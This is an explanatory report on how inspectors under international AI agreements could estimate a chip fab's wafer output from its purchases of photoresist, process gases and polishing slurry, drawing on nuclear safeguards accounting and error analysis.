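# Estimating semiconductor wafer output from purchases of photoresist, process gases and polishing slurry

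## What chip factories use up, and why it might reveal how many wafers they make

A semiconductor factory, or fab, makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. It builds the circuits in layers, and for nearly every layer it buys materials that it uses only once. Photoresist is a light-sensitive coating that transfers a pattern to the wafer. Process gases deposit films, etch them and clean the chambers where films form. Polishing slurry, an abrasive liquid, flattens the surface between layers. A fab uses more of all three when it processes more wafers, so someone who knew its total consumption of one material could in principle divide that by the amount used per wafer to get the number of wafers processed.

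The idea is relevant to proposed international agreements on AI, because many of them depend on knowing how many AI chips exist. No published study appears to have derived a wafer count from purchases.

### One layer, step by step

*How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes fabrication as hundreds of steps, many of which repeat one short cycle. Advanced fabs run this cycle on wafers 300 mm across.

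The fab first deposits a film of insulator, metal or semiconductor. In a common method, gas flows into a sealed chamber holding the wafer, and part of it reacts to form a solid film on the wafer's surface. A pump removes the rest. Film also builds up on the chamber walls, so the fab periodically cleans them with a gas, often nitrogen trifluoride, that adds nothing to the chip.

The factory then coats the wafer with photoresist. A nozzle drops the liquid onto the wafer, which spins and throws most of it off the edge. A dry coat 100 nanometres thick on a 300 mm wafer has a volume of about 7 microlitres, a fraction of one drop. If the nozzle dispensed 1 millilitre, to use a round number for illustration, the coat would be less than 1 per cent of that volume. The rest would be solvent that evaporates and resist that is wasted.

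A lithography machine then projects ultraviolet light onto the resist in the pattern of a photomask, a kind of stencil. Deep-ultraviolet machines need fresh supplies of a neon-based gas mixture for their lasers, and extreme-ultraviolet machines need a steady flow of hydrogen. None of this gas becomes part of the chip. A developer liquid dissolves part of the resist, leaving gaps through which the fab etches the film beneath. For fine features, the fab usually etches with a plasma made from gases that contain fluorine or chlorine. The plasma turns the exposed film into vapour, which a pump removes along with any unreacted gas. The fab then strips the remaining resist, so none of the few microlitres left after spinning stay on the wafer. Where the next layer needs a flat surface, a machine presses the wafer against a moving pad wet with slurry, a step known as chemical mechanical polishing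 (CMP). The spent slurry goes to waste treatment.

A finished wafer holds only traces of the resist, slurry and etching gas used to make it. It keeps only the part of the deposition gas that became film and remained after later etching and polishing. Taking a chip apart therefore can't show how much the fab consumed in making it. That figure has to come from records, mainly of the fab's purchases, corrected for stocks, returns and resales.

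Photoresist, process gases and polishing slurry are a small part of what a fab uses. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on the environmental risks of AI, reports that semiconductor manufacturing uses about 500 chemicals. A fab uses resist, gas and slurry mostly when it is processing wafers, so they may track output more closely than electricity does. Electricity is easier to meter, but a fab needs it to condition clean room air even when no wafers are moving.

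### Wafer starts, passes and nodes

Fabs usually state their volume in wafer starts, the number of blank wafers that enter production, often per month. Wafer output is the number that finish processing, before they are cut into chips. Output is lower than starts because some wafers break or fail during processing, and it lags behind starts because processing takes months in an advanced fab. A wafer scrapped halfway through has already used up a good part of its materials.

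A layer is one patterned level of the chip. Advanced chips need dozens, and some layers need more than one coat of resist because a single exposure cannot print the pattern finely enough. Material use therefore tracks wafer passes most closely. A wafer pass is one wafer going once through one tool for one processing step. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month on a process with 70 coats of resist runs 3.5 million passes a month through its coating tools. An inspector who correctly inferred that number from resist purchases, but wrongly believed that the process needed 80 coats, would report 43,750 wafers and miss one in eight.

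The number of passes depends on the node, or generation of manufacturing process, such as 28 nm or 3 nm. (The number is a label and no longer measures anything on the chip.) *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026), a study of the industry's social and environmental costs, reports that wafers with finer patterning take more chemicals and materials, so a litre of resist can correspond to different numbers of wafers at an old fab and a new one. Estimating output therefore requires knowing the use per wafer, which is the amount of a material that a given process consumes for each wafer it makes. This figure has to include materials used on non-product wafers, which are run for testing, monitoring and development and yield nothing for sale.

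Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could bound a fab's production from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. A machine count gives only a bound because a fab keeps each machine for years, and the purchase record is the same whether the machine runs day and night or stands idle. Fabs have to keep buying materials, and over time those orders rise and fall with production.

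### Why an inspector would want the number

The most detailed draft of an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give each state 120 days to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, move it into a declared facility and enter its chips in a register. It would also let the treaty's governing council cap yearly production of AI chips. Both provisions require a production figure that does not come from the state under inspection. For the register, that figure must also cover chips that left the fab before any inspector arrived.

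Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They also cannot rule out that a state actively hiding chips could conceal facilities holding the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

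That subtraction is only as accurate as the total. If a fab had secretly made extra chips, they would add to the hidden stock without changing either number. A check on past production could catch this error.

Suppose one wafer gives 50 usable AI chips and a fab starts 50,000 wafers a month. Both are round numbers, assumed to show the scale of the problem. The whole stock of 20.2 million chips then corresponds to about 400,000 wafers, and a missing million chips to 20,000 wafers, which the fab would start in twelve days. If all the missing wafers came from that one fab in one year, they would make up about three per cent of its production, and a materials account would have to be at least that accurate to detect them. A less accurate account might reveal a secret production line but fail to detect a million missing chips.

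An inspector also can't tell from a wafer count alone how many AI chips a fab made, because some of the processes that make AI chips also make smartphone chips, as Scher and colleagues point out. If a fab makes both AI chips and other chips, the count gives only the maximum number of wafers that could have held AI chips, and the inspector needs other evidence to determine what was on them.

### What the verification proposals say about materials

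The idea of monitoring a fab's materials goes back at least to Baker (2023). An appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* discusses how inspectors might check national accounts of AI chips. Baker imagines a treaty under which states report the location, specifications and identifying number of every advanced AI chip, along with the machines that make them. To detect under-reported production at a declared fab, Baker lists instruments on the machines or their power supply, monitoring at the perimeter for undeclared shipments, and monitoring of the fab's procurement for undeclared purchases of chip-making materials. To detect a secret fab, inspectors would instead monitor the suppliers' sales.

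Procurement monitoring has a nuclear precedent. The 2015 agreement with Iran required the country to seek approval through a UN channel for a wide range of nuclear-related purchases. Even so, Baker labels the appendix "not a policy suggestion". It is meant to show that states could build a reliable system mainly from methods that have worked before.

Baker's scheme checks for undeclared purchases, so a fab could evade it by declaring all its slurry and gas and lying only about how many wafers it made. Catching that lie would require estimating how many wafers the declared materials should have produced, which Baker does not do.

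Wasil and colleagues come close to the same step. One of their ten methods is analysing customs data on hardware, equipment and raw materials, but the warning sign they describe is a surge in imports of finished AI chips, and they concede that a state could evade the method by making chips at home. They do reason from input to output for data centres, where they measure the electricity used and convert it into an estimate of the computation done. The same method applied to a fab, with resist or gas in place of electricity, would be a materials account.

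The simplest objection to tracking raw materials is that they may not be specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. Scher and Thiergart (2024) raise this doubt in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey of possible measures. In one of these measures, intelligence agencies and an international body would track the chip supply chain, from raw materials to machines and clean-room parts. Scher and Thiergart rate its feasibility as medium, with one to three years of preparation, and leave the details to future work.

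This doubt is serious for national totals, because AI chips are a very small share of what a country's fabs make, but it matters less at a single leading-edge plant. Scher and colleagues say that most AI chips are made with versions of one process, the five-nanometre node of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and that probably only two or three plants support it. At those plants, an inspector would be dividing the total among a known mix of products.

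Most of the literature since Baker's appendix relies on more direct methods. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and propose cameras, interviews and inspections there. The inspections would include inventory audits, which could cover the chemical store, though Scher and Thiergart do not mention this. The draft agreement would monitor "key inputs to chip production", but its example is the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, want verification to show that no actor has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of AI chips. Their six layers of verification are security features on the chip, two kinds of monitoring device attached to it, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Ilhan, Withers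 and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, address a related problem, how to confirm the integrity of the hardware itself.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals in July 2026 and found production tracking in six and fab inspections in three. Their table has no row for consumables. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that the proposals overlook them, because the table merges narrower measures into broad categories and leaves out Baker's 2023 appendix. None of the proposals discussed here converts a quantity of resist, gas or slurry into a number of wafers.

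Inspectors who can count wafers at the fab may have little need to estimate future production from purchases of materials. Purchase records could be more useful for estimating past production, because invoices for last year's gas may still exist, while cameras installed next year will not show what the fab made last year. The most similar method is nuclear archaeology, which reconstructs a state's past output of weapons material from physical traces and records.

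Environmental researchers already do the reverse calculation, estimating chemical use from chip output. *ForgetMeNot* (2025), a model of the "forever chemicals" used in making computing hardware, uses published chip counts and public inventories of toxic releases to estimate how much each source in a fab uses. An inspector could borrow such usage factors only with care. If a factor is based on a fab's reported output, using it to check that same report is circular, because any wafers the fab left out have already inflated the factor.

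### Three questions to put to the same records

How much the records can tell an inspector depends on what the inspector already knows. Write M for the amount of a material consumed, u for its use per wafer and W for the number of wafers. Then

M = u × W

and there are three different things to do with it.

Without a declared output figure, an analyst has to estimate output by computing W = M / u, as an intelligence agency would for a closed country. Any error in u then causes an error in W. An analyst who thinks a wafer takes 20 per cent less slurry than it does will overestimate the number of wafers by 25 per cent. Outsiders struggle to find good values of u because, as *ForgetMeNot* notes, fabs typically keep their process data private.

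Testing a declared figure is easier. The state has supplied W, so the inspector checks whether M / W, the implied material use per wafer, is plausible for that process. With access to the fab, the inspector can read the recipes and repeat the test for several materials. The fab has a reason to exaggerate its use per wafer, however. To hide one wafer in ten, it must persuade the inspector that each wafer takes about 11 per cent more resist, gases and slurry than it does. An implausible ratio discredits the declaration, but hidden output can go undetected if it is small enough to keep the ratio within the plausible range.

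To detect a change over time, an inspector compares a fab with its own past. If use per wafer, u, has stayed the same, it cancels out, so W₂ / W₁ = M₂ / M₁ and the inspector does not need to know it. Suppose consumption rises by 20 per cent in a year when the fab reports 5 per cent more wafers. Either use per wafer has risen by about 14 per cent, perhaps because the fab moved to a finer node, or the declaration has left wafers out, and the inspector can ask the fab which it is. But the comparison cannot detect steady cheating, because omitting the same tenth of wafers every year does not change the ratio of consumption to reported wafers.

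## The arithmetic of the balance and how its errors add up

Invoices record what a fab bought, but the formula M = u × W needs what it consumed. A mass balance makes the correction:

M = P + S₁ − S₂ − R − X

P is purchases during the period, S₁ the opening stock, S₂ the closing stock, R returns, and X resales and transfers to other plants. For a gas, R includes the heel, the gas left in a cylinder when the fab sends it back.

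A second equation converts consumption into wafers:

W = M × (1 − n) / u

Here n is the share of the material that goes onto non-product wafers, so u covers only wafers made for sale. An analyst can also fold n into u, as the simpler formula does. It helps to keep them apart because the evidence differs: recipes give u, while n comes from the fab's logs of test and monitor wafers. Use per wafer is in turn a sum over all the passes that use the material:

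u = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ

where v₁ is the amount used in the first pass and k is the number of passes. The amounts can vary a good deal from pass to pass, so multiplying an average by k is safe only if the average reflects the real mix.

### A worked example

This example uses invented round figures. A fab buys 42,000 litres of resist in a year, begins with 6,000 litres in store, ends with 7,000 and returns 1,000 litres of expired stock, so it consumes 40,000 litres. A tenth of that goes onto non-product wafers, which leaves 36,000 litres. Each product wafer needs 40 coats of 1.5 millilitres, or 60 millilitres in total, so the estimate is 600,000 wafers.

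This figure measures how much coating the fab did in the year, expressed in wafers, and can differ slightly from its wafer output. Some of the resist went onto wafers that were still unfinished at the end of December, and some of the wafers finished that January had received most of their coats the year before. At a fab with steady output, the two effects cancel. If processing takes three months and output is growing by 20 per cent a year, the figure exceeds output by about 2 per cent. The value of n should include resist used on scrapped wafers.

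### How the errors combine

Suppose the inspector is unsure of the number of coats by 10 per cent and of the volume per coat by 15 per cent. Gaps in the logs of non-product wafers add an error of 5 per cent, and gaps in the stock and return records another 5 per cent. Treat each figure as a standard error, meaning that the true value lies within that distance of the estimate about two-thirds of the time. When an estimate comes from multiplying and dividing independent quantities, the squares of their relative errors add:

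√(10² + 15² + 5² + 5²) ≈ 19 per cent

On 600,000 wafers that is 116,000. The rule is an approximation that works best for small errors. Because u is in the denominator, the real range extends somewhat further above 600,000 than below it.

Because the errors are squared before they are added, the largest one, in the volume per coat, accounts for 60 per cent of the combined variance in this example. The stock records account for less than 7 per cent. A perfect audit of the chemical store would reduce the combined error only from 19.4 to 18.7 per cent, whereas halving the error in the volume per coat would reduce it to about 14 per cent. An inspector with one day at the fab would therefore do better to measure the volume the nozzles dispense than to count drums in the store.

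Stock errors can also partly cancel. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, the documentation for a nuclear accounting tool, derives this effect for a plant that measures its opening and closing inventories with the same uncalibrated bias. If the imaginary fab's tank gauge reads 10 per cent high on both dates, the inspector records 6,600 and 7,700 litres. The calculated increase is then 1,100 litres instead of 1,000, an error of only 100 litres. Independent 10 per cent errors on the two dates would typically cause an error of about 900 litres in the change in stock.

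### Adding more materials

The inspector could repeat the estimate with a process gas and a slurry. If each estimate had the same 19 per cent error and all the errors were independent, averaging the three estimates would divide the error by √3, to about 11 per cent.

They are not independent, though. A process with more layers has more coats of resist, and usually more etching and polishing steps as well. A wrong layer count therefore pushes all three wafer counts in the same direction. Averaging reduces the other errors but leaves this one untouched:

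√(10² + (15² + 5² + 5²) / 3) ≈ 14 per cent

The combined error is then 83,000 wafers. This may be a little low, because it treats the error on non-product wafers as independent for each material, although the same test wafers may go through coating, etching and polishing. If that error is also shared, the combined error is closer to 87,000 wafers.

Nuclear inspectors face the same limit. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (Burr, Krieger and colleagues, 2016) analyses measurements by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. It splits each measurement error into a random part, which varies from item to item, and a systematic part, which all the measurements in one inspection share. Taking more measurements reduces only the random part. In the fab example, the shared error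 in layer count keeps the uncertainty from falling below 10 per cent, or 60,000 wafers, however many materials the inspector adds.

### When a gap counts as evidence

In nuclear accounting, the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines material unaccounted for (MUF) as the difference between the inventory implied by the books and the inventory found by a physical count. The book figure is opening inventory plus receipts, minus shipments and other removals. For countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero. For powders and liquids, inspectors expect some discrepancy even when no material has been diverted, because no measurement is exact. They therefore judge MUF against its standard error, σMUF, which they calculate by combining the errors in every term of the balance.

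A fab cannot close its account in this way, because nobody can weigh the resist after it has gone to waste. The nearest equivalent is the consumption that the declared wafers fail to explain:

unexplained material = M − W(declared) × u / (1 − n)

If the imaginary fab made 600,000 wafers but declared 529,000, about 4,700 of its 40,000 litres would be unexplained. The standard error of that figure is much larger than in nuclear accounting, mainly because it includes uncertainty about the recipe as well as the measurements.

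The inspector must then choose a threshold above which to raise an alarm. A low threshold will accuse honest fabs, and a high one will let cheats through. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 1.645 standard errors gives a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of exceeding that threshold, the true loss must lie another 1.645 standard errors above it. The smallest loss that the inspector can reliably detect is therefore

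3.29 × relative error × throughput

Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, describes how Marvin Miller of MIT applied this formula to Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant in 1990. Assuming a measurement error of 1 per cent and one stocktaking a year, he found that the smallest detectable diversion was 246 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA's goal was to detect 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb.

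For the imaginary fab, the same formula gives these results:

| Materials used | Standard error | In wafers | Smallest hidden run detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 116,000 | 382,000 |
| 3 | 14% | 83,000 | 273,000 |
| 10 | 11% | 68,000 | 223,000 |
| No limit | 10% | 60,000 | 197,000 |

These can be compared with a hidden run of one million AI accelerators, each built from two large dies (a die is one piece of silicon cut from the wafer). If a wafer gives 28 good dies, an assumed figure, the run takes about 71,000 wafers. The earlier example of a missing million chips took only 20,000, because each accelerator uses two dies and a smaller share of them work. The assumed 28 may be low. Epoch AI's methodology for its dataset on AI chip components puts typical die yields at advanced nodes at 50 to 85 per cent. A wafer has room for about 60 dies of 800 square millimetres, so those yields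 would give 30 to 51 good ones. At 50 good dies per wafer, the run would take 40,000 wafers and be even harder to find.

Even at 71,000 wafers, the run is smaller than one standard error of the three-material estimate. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the inspector would detect it about 22 per cent of the time. To detect it reliably, the inspector would need a standard error of about 3.6 per cent.

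The 95 and 5 per cent figures are conventions. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* records that an advisory group proposed numerical detection goals to the agency in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning, not as requirements. Lyman would accept more false alarms to improve the chance of catching a diversion. For chips, more false alarms would do diplomatic harm. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, annual tests of 20 honest fabs would produce one false accusation a year on average, and a lower alarm threshold would produce more.

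A fab that knew the size of the inspector's error could exploit it without forging invoices. The IAEA uses the term "diversion into MUF" for the nuclear version, in which the operator removes material, leaves the loss visible in the accounts and relies on σMUF being large enough to mask it. It also warns of "MUF tuners", entries such as discards and transfers to waste that an operator can adjust to reduce the discrepancy if nobody verifies them. A fab could adjust the non-product share in the same way. Raising the declared share from 10 to about 21 per cent would account for all the resist used in the hidden run.

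### Calibrating on the fab's own past

Most of the 19 per cent error comes from not knowing the recipe, and that part of the error cancels out when an inspector compares the fab with its own past. Suppose inspectors count 600,000 finished wafers in a year when the fab consumed 40,000 litres of resist. The fab then uses 67 millilitres per finished wafer, including the resist used on test wafers, and the inspectors can apply that ratio to other years.

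Only the drift in the ratio remains. If the ratio varies by 3 per cent from year to year (again an assumed figure), the standard error falls to 18,000 wafers and the smallest detectable run to 59,000, so the hidden run of 71,000 would be detectable. The IAEA similarly estimates the size of its measurement errors from past differences between operators' and inspectors' figures, separately for each facility, type of material and method of measurement.

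This works less well when the history is short, because the inspectors have to estimate the normal drift from the same few years. Burr, Bonner and colleagues show the size of this effect in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*. With only ten past values, an inspector who wants to be 99 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 5 per cent must set the threshold at 3.74 estimated standard deviations, instead of 1.645. With 30 past values the multiplier is 2.52. For the imaginary fab, the smallest detectable run would rise back to roughly 100,000 wafers with ten years of history. Quarterly balances would supply past values sooner, but each would be noisier, because a single late delivery or miscounted store is a larger share of a quarter's consumption than of a year's.

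Calibration also requires at least one period in which someone other than the fab counted the wafers, and it is no longer valid once the fab changes its process. An inspector reconstructing production from before the agreement would have to argue that the old recipe resembled the one measured later. Archived recipes could support that argument, but the 3 per cent figure would no longer apply.

### Why a constant bias is worse than a random error

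A register of AI chips depends on total production over several years, so it matters whether the errors in the yearly estimates are random or constant. Suppose the imaginary fab makes 600,000 wafers a year for five years. If the error is 3 per cent a year and independent each time, overestimates partly offset underestimates, and the error on the total grows with the square root of the number of years, to about 40,000 wafers. If the estimate is 3 per cent too low every year, the errors add up to 90,000 wafers. At 28 good dies per wafer, that is enough for 1.26 million two-die accelerators, five times as many as could be missing after one year, although the error is still 3 per cent of the total.

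Lyman describes this happening at two Japanese nuclear plants. At a plutonium fuel factory in Tokaimura that started up in 1988, powder stuck to the equipment and collected in cracks, so the error always appeared as a loss. By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kilograms. The operator had built a system to measure the powder in place, but its uncertainty was about 15 per cent, so the IAEA could not rule out that a bomb's worth of plutonium had been diverted. The operator eventually spent $100 million to remove, clean and replace equipment, and reported in 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kilograms.

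The other case is the Tokai reprocessing plant, which began operating in 1977. In 2003 Japan admitted a cumulative gap of 206 kilograms between the plutonium that should have arrived in spent fuel and the amount the plant had measured. That was nearly 3 per cent of the plutonium the plant was thought to have processed. A few months later Japan attributed 147 kilograms of it to liquid waste, fuel cladding and radioactive decay, which left 59 kilograms unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know those figures so precisely. The equivalent in a fab might be a nozzle that dispenses slightly more than its recipe specifies, or a waste stream that nobody meters.

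The difference between random error and constant bias also affects how often an inspector should close the account. Sandia National Laboratories reports a finding from the nuclear literature that, when a slow loss is spread over a fixed period, a single balance over the whole period is more likely to detect it than any combination of tests on shorter balances. Shorter balances do help to date a loss, and the finding does not hold for sudden losses. Suppose the imaginary fab hides 12,000 wafers a year. After one year, that is two-thirds of an 18,000-wafer random error. After five years, the 60,000 hidden wafers are about one and a half times the accumulated random error. But if the error is a constant bias of unknown size, perhaps 18,000 wafers a year, waiting does not help, because the accumulated bias grows as fast as the hidden stock.

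### Fabs that make several products

So far we have assumed that the fab makes a single product. A fab that makes two products has two unknown wafer counts, and one material gives only one equation. A second material gives a second equation, and the inspector can solve for both counts if the products use the two materials in different proportions.

Suppose a fab makes logic wafers that each take 60 millilitres of resist and 0.5 kilograms of a gas, and memory wafers that each take 30 millilitres and 1 kilogram. Over a year it consumes 24,000 litres of resist and 350,000 kilograms of gas. Writing L for logic wafers and N for memory wafers,

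60 L + 30 N = 24,000,000

0.5 L + N = 350,000

and the solution is 300,000 logic wafers and 200,000 memory wafers. If the inspector's resist figure is 1 per cent too high, the estimate of logic wafers rises by about 5,300, or 1.8 per cent.

Suppose the fab makes AI chips and phone chips on the same process. An AI wafer takes 60 millilitres of resist and 0.50 kilograms of gas, and a phone wafer, with slightly fewer layers, takes 57 millilitres and 0.48 kilograms. The fab makes 300,000 of each. If the inspector knew the exact totals of resist and gas used, he or she could solve two equations for the two wafer counts. But if the resist total is 1 per cent too high, the solution becomes 862,000 AI wafers and minus 285,000 phone wafers.

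The ratio of resist to gas is almost the same for both products, so the second equation nearly repeats the first. If the ratios were identical, even perfectly precise figures could not separate the products. Likewise, separating five products takes at least five materials, and no product's pattern of use can be a weighted sum of the others'. Having more materials than products is better still, because the inspector can then find the wafer counts that best fit all the equations and check whether any material's purchases are inconsistent with the rest.

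Where the equations cannot give one reliable answer, they can still give bounds. The inspector finds the smallest and largest numbers of AI wafers that fit the data, allowing for error in each total and ruling out negative wafer counts. This is a linear programme, which ordinary software solves quickly. With an error of up to 1 per cent either way on both materials, the fab's total lies between about 582,000 and 619,000 wafers, and the number of AI wafers could be anything from zero to 591,000.

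Other evidence can narrow that range. If phone makers' records show that the fab supplied between 250,000 and 350,000 phone wafers, it must have made between about 247,000 and 353,000 AI wafers. Nearly all of the improvement comes from those records, while the materials provide a firm total from which to subtract the phone wafers. For a treaty that caps AI chips, the upper bound may matter most.

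### How small a share AI chips take

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took about 10 per cent of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025, up from about 7 per cent in 2024. It counts wafers made at the 3 nm and 5 nm nodes, including the variant sold as 4 nm. Its quarterly estimates for 2025 add up to about 3.8 million such wafers, so these chips would have taken roughly 380,000. A 10 per cent error in the total is therefore as large as the four companies' entire AI production. The hidden run of 71,000 wafers would be less than 2 per cent of the total, and detecting it reliably would require a standard error of about 0.6 per cent.

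Epoch AI estimates TSMC's wafer output by dividing revenue from each node by an estimated price per wafer. This is the same kind of calculation as dividing resist by use per wafer, and it is open to the same kind of error. For the 3 nm node, Epoch AI assumes a median price of $20,000 in every quarter, and its quarterly counts for 2025 exceed those of the research firm SemiAnalysis by 4 to 13 per cent. Because its counts are higher in all four quarters, the differences do not cancel, and its total for the year is about 8 per cent higher. Epoch AI suspects that the fixed price is part of the cause. These two outside estimates from commercial data differ by less than the 14 per cent error in the three-material example. For a company that publishes its revenue by node, a materials account without calibration would be a useful independent check, but its estimate would probably not be more precise.

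Product mix is much less of a problem later in the supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the same four companies took about 87 per cent of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, the packaging method that joins AI dies to their memory, and about 90 per cent by value of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory inside the package. With so few other buyers, an unexplained remainder can be informative. In the last quarter of 2024, 36 per cent of the high-bandwidth memory supply, worth about $2.65 billion, did not match any demand from the four companies. Epoch AI connects this with reports that Chinese firms were stockpiling before US export controls took effect that December. The unmatched share fell to 15 per cent in the next quarter. Epoch AI cautions that the remainder can also reflect unused capacity, stocks held by suppliers or errors in the model. For advanced logic wafers, the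 remainder is about 90 per cent in any year, mostly phone and computer chips.

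## How much each processing step uses, and how that changes between nodes

Published figures don't justify the worked example's assumption that an inspector knows the volume of resist in each coat to within 15 per cent and the number of coats to within 10 per cent. The figures come from patents, models and trials on particular machines, and can differ severalfold for the same kind of step.

To calculate use per wafer, a model has to put a number on every pass. Rolin (2022), in *The Environmental Footprint of Si Chip Manufacturing*, shows how the "virtual fab" of imec, a Belgian research centre for chip technology, does this. In simplified notation, the amount used in one pass is

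v = r / t

where r is the amount of a material that a tool consumes per hour in a given step, and t is the number of wafers it processes per hour. A polishing machine that takes 12 litres of slurry an hour and polishes 60 wafers uses 0.2 litres per wafer. If it slows to 40 wafers an hour and the slurry keeps running, the figure rises to 0.3 litres. The same recipe can therefore have a different use per wafer in a busy fab and a slack one.

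### Resist per coat

In the late 1990s a coating machine typically dispensed 3 to 5 millilitres of resist on a 200 mm wafer and spun off 97 to 99 per cent of it. Peterson (1999), in *VOC Emissions Reduction from Photolithographic Processes*, tested a way to use less, with help from staff at a Motorola fab. The machine dispensed 1 millilitre while the wafer spun at 6,000 revolutions a minute, which wetted the whole surface. The wafer then slowed to 2,000 revolutions a minute and the machine dispensed a second millilitre, which spread easily over the first. This method used about 2 millilitres instead of 5 and produced a film as thick and even as before.

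In Peterson's measurements, film thickness depended on the resist's viscosity and the spin speed. The fitted formula does not include the volume dispensed. A fab could therefore cut its resist use by 60 per cent without leaving any sign on the wafer. An inspector still using the old figure for resist per wafer would then count only 40 per cent of the wafers.

Resist is expensive, so fabs have a strong reason to use less of it. *Lithography cost savings through resist reduction and monitoring program* (Couteau, Lindauer and colleagues, 2011), which was led from the chipmaker Spansion, describes how to reduce dispensed volumes by up to 60 per cent. Very small doses are risky because any interruption in the flow can leave part of the wafer bare, and the fab must then coat it again or scrap it. The team therefore paired the smaller doses with a monitor that tracks every dispense on every wafer.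 Where a fab has kept such logs, they would be better evidence than its resist purchases, because they record each coat directly.

The most recent volumes come from a TSMC patent, *Method and Apparatus for Coating Photo Resist over a Substrate* (2023), in which Feng, Lee and colleagues describe coating a 300 mm wafer with 0.35 to 0.65 millilitres of resist for films 30 to 50 nanometres thick. That is 23 to 43% of the 1.5 millilitres in the worked example. They give cost as their reason, noting that resist for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) exposure costs much more than the deep-ultraviolet kind. A patent shows what a company has tried, and TSMC's fabs may use other volumes in production.

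The patent's failed trials may be more useful to an inspector than its successful ones because they help show the least resist that will coat a wafer. In one trial, 0.4 millilitres coated the wafer properly and 0.3 did not. In another, 0.5 worked and 0.4 failed. If the minimum is about 0.4 millilitres, a litre of resist gives at most 2,500 coats, enough for about 36 wafers with 70 coats each. An inspector could use this minimum to set an upper limit on output without knowing the fab's actual recipe, though a better coating method would raise the limit.

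Resist use measured at the nozzle will be lower than use calculated from purchases, because fabs throw away resist when they flush a supply line or change a filter, and some bottles expire.

### Gas per deposition, etch and clean

The amount of gas used in one pass is the flow rate multiplied by the time. Engineers measure flow in standard litres per minute. A standard litre is the amount of gas that fills one litre at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure, which is 3.2 grams for the cleaning gas nitrogen trifluoride (NF₃).

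eTesters' *Paragon 8.0 Slm NF3 Flow Intelligent Remote Plasma Source*, a product listing, describes a device that breaks NF₃ apart before it enters the chamber. It takes up to 8 standard litres a minute, or 25 grams. If a clean lasts one minute at full flow (an assumed time) and the fab cleans after every wafer, each deposition pass uses 25 grams of NF₃. If it cleans after every fifth wafer, each pass uses 5 grams. The interval between cleans matters as much as the flow, and a fab can change either.

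A fab can change how much gas it uses to clean a chamber fairly freely, because there is no wafer inside during a clean. Beu (2005), in *Reduction of Perfluorocompound (PFC) Emissions*, a survey for an industry consortium, gives this as the reason fabs looked for savings there first. One method is to monitor the exhaust and stop the gas once the chamber walls are clean. Philips reported using 34 to 47 per cent less hexafluoroethane, an older cleaning gas, after adopting this kind of detection. In an experiment described in Semiconductor Digest, engineers cut gas use by 81 per cent by adjusting the conditions of a clean that removes silicon nitride. They then ran 475 test wafers over a month and found the deposited films within their normal limits. After a change of that size, the same gas purchases would cover more than five times as many cleans.

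The mass of a deposited film sets the minimum amount of gas needed to make it. A 100-nanometre layer of tungsten across a 300 mm wafer weighs 0.14 grams, and the fab needs at least 0.22 grams of tungsten hexafluoride (WF₆) to deposit it. The same thickness of silicon dioxide needs at least 8 milligrams of silane. Actual consumption is higher, because some gas coats the chamber walls and some leaves unreacted. If only a fifth of the WF₆ became film on the wafer, the tungsten layer would take 1.1 grams. An inspector can measure the film on a finished wafer but needs the fab's own data to know what fraction of the gas became film.

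Etching gives no such minimum for the gas a fab buys, since much of the gas never reacts. ITRS's *Environment, Safety, and Health* (2013), part of the chip industry's technology roadmap, reports that etching plasmas are often designed to break down only 10 to 30 per cent of the gas they receive. The amount used depends on the flow the engineer sets. An etch with carbon tetrafluoride uses about 0.4 grams, assuming a flow of 0.1 standard litres a minute for one minute, but deep etches can take much longer.

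*A Hybrid Life Cycle Inventory of Nano-Scale Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Krishnan, Boyd and colleagues, 2008) is one of the most detailed public inventories of such figures. It models a 130 nm microprocessor on 300 mm wafers as 195 steps, of which 53 are distinct and the rest repeat with modifications. The data came mainly from recipes and from a measurement programme that the toolmaker Applied Materials ran between 2002 and 2006. For most steps, the mass going in matched the mass coming out to within 10 per cent, a respectable result for one tool running a known recipe. Krishnan and colleagues warn against applying the figures to any specific product without care, because recipes and the number of steps vary.

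### Slurry per polish

Slurry use is also flow multiplied by time, but public figures for particular recipes are harder to find. If a polisher runs 200 millilitres a minute for one minute, each polish uses 200 millilitres. The volume purchased may be very different, because fabs can buy slurry as a concentrate and add water. A fab that mixes one part concentrate with three parts water buys 50 millilitres for each of these polishes, and an inspector who mistook the concentrate for ready-to-use slurry would estimate a quarter of the true number of polishes.

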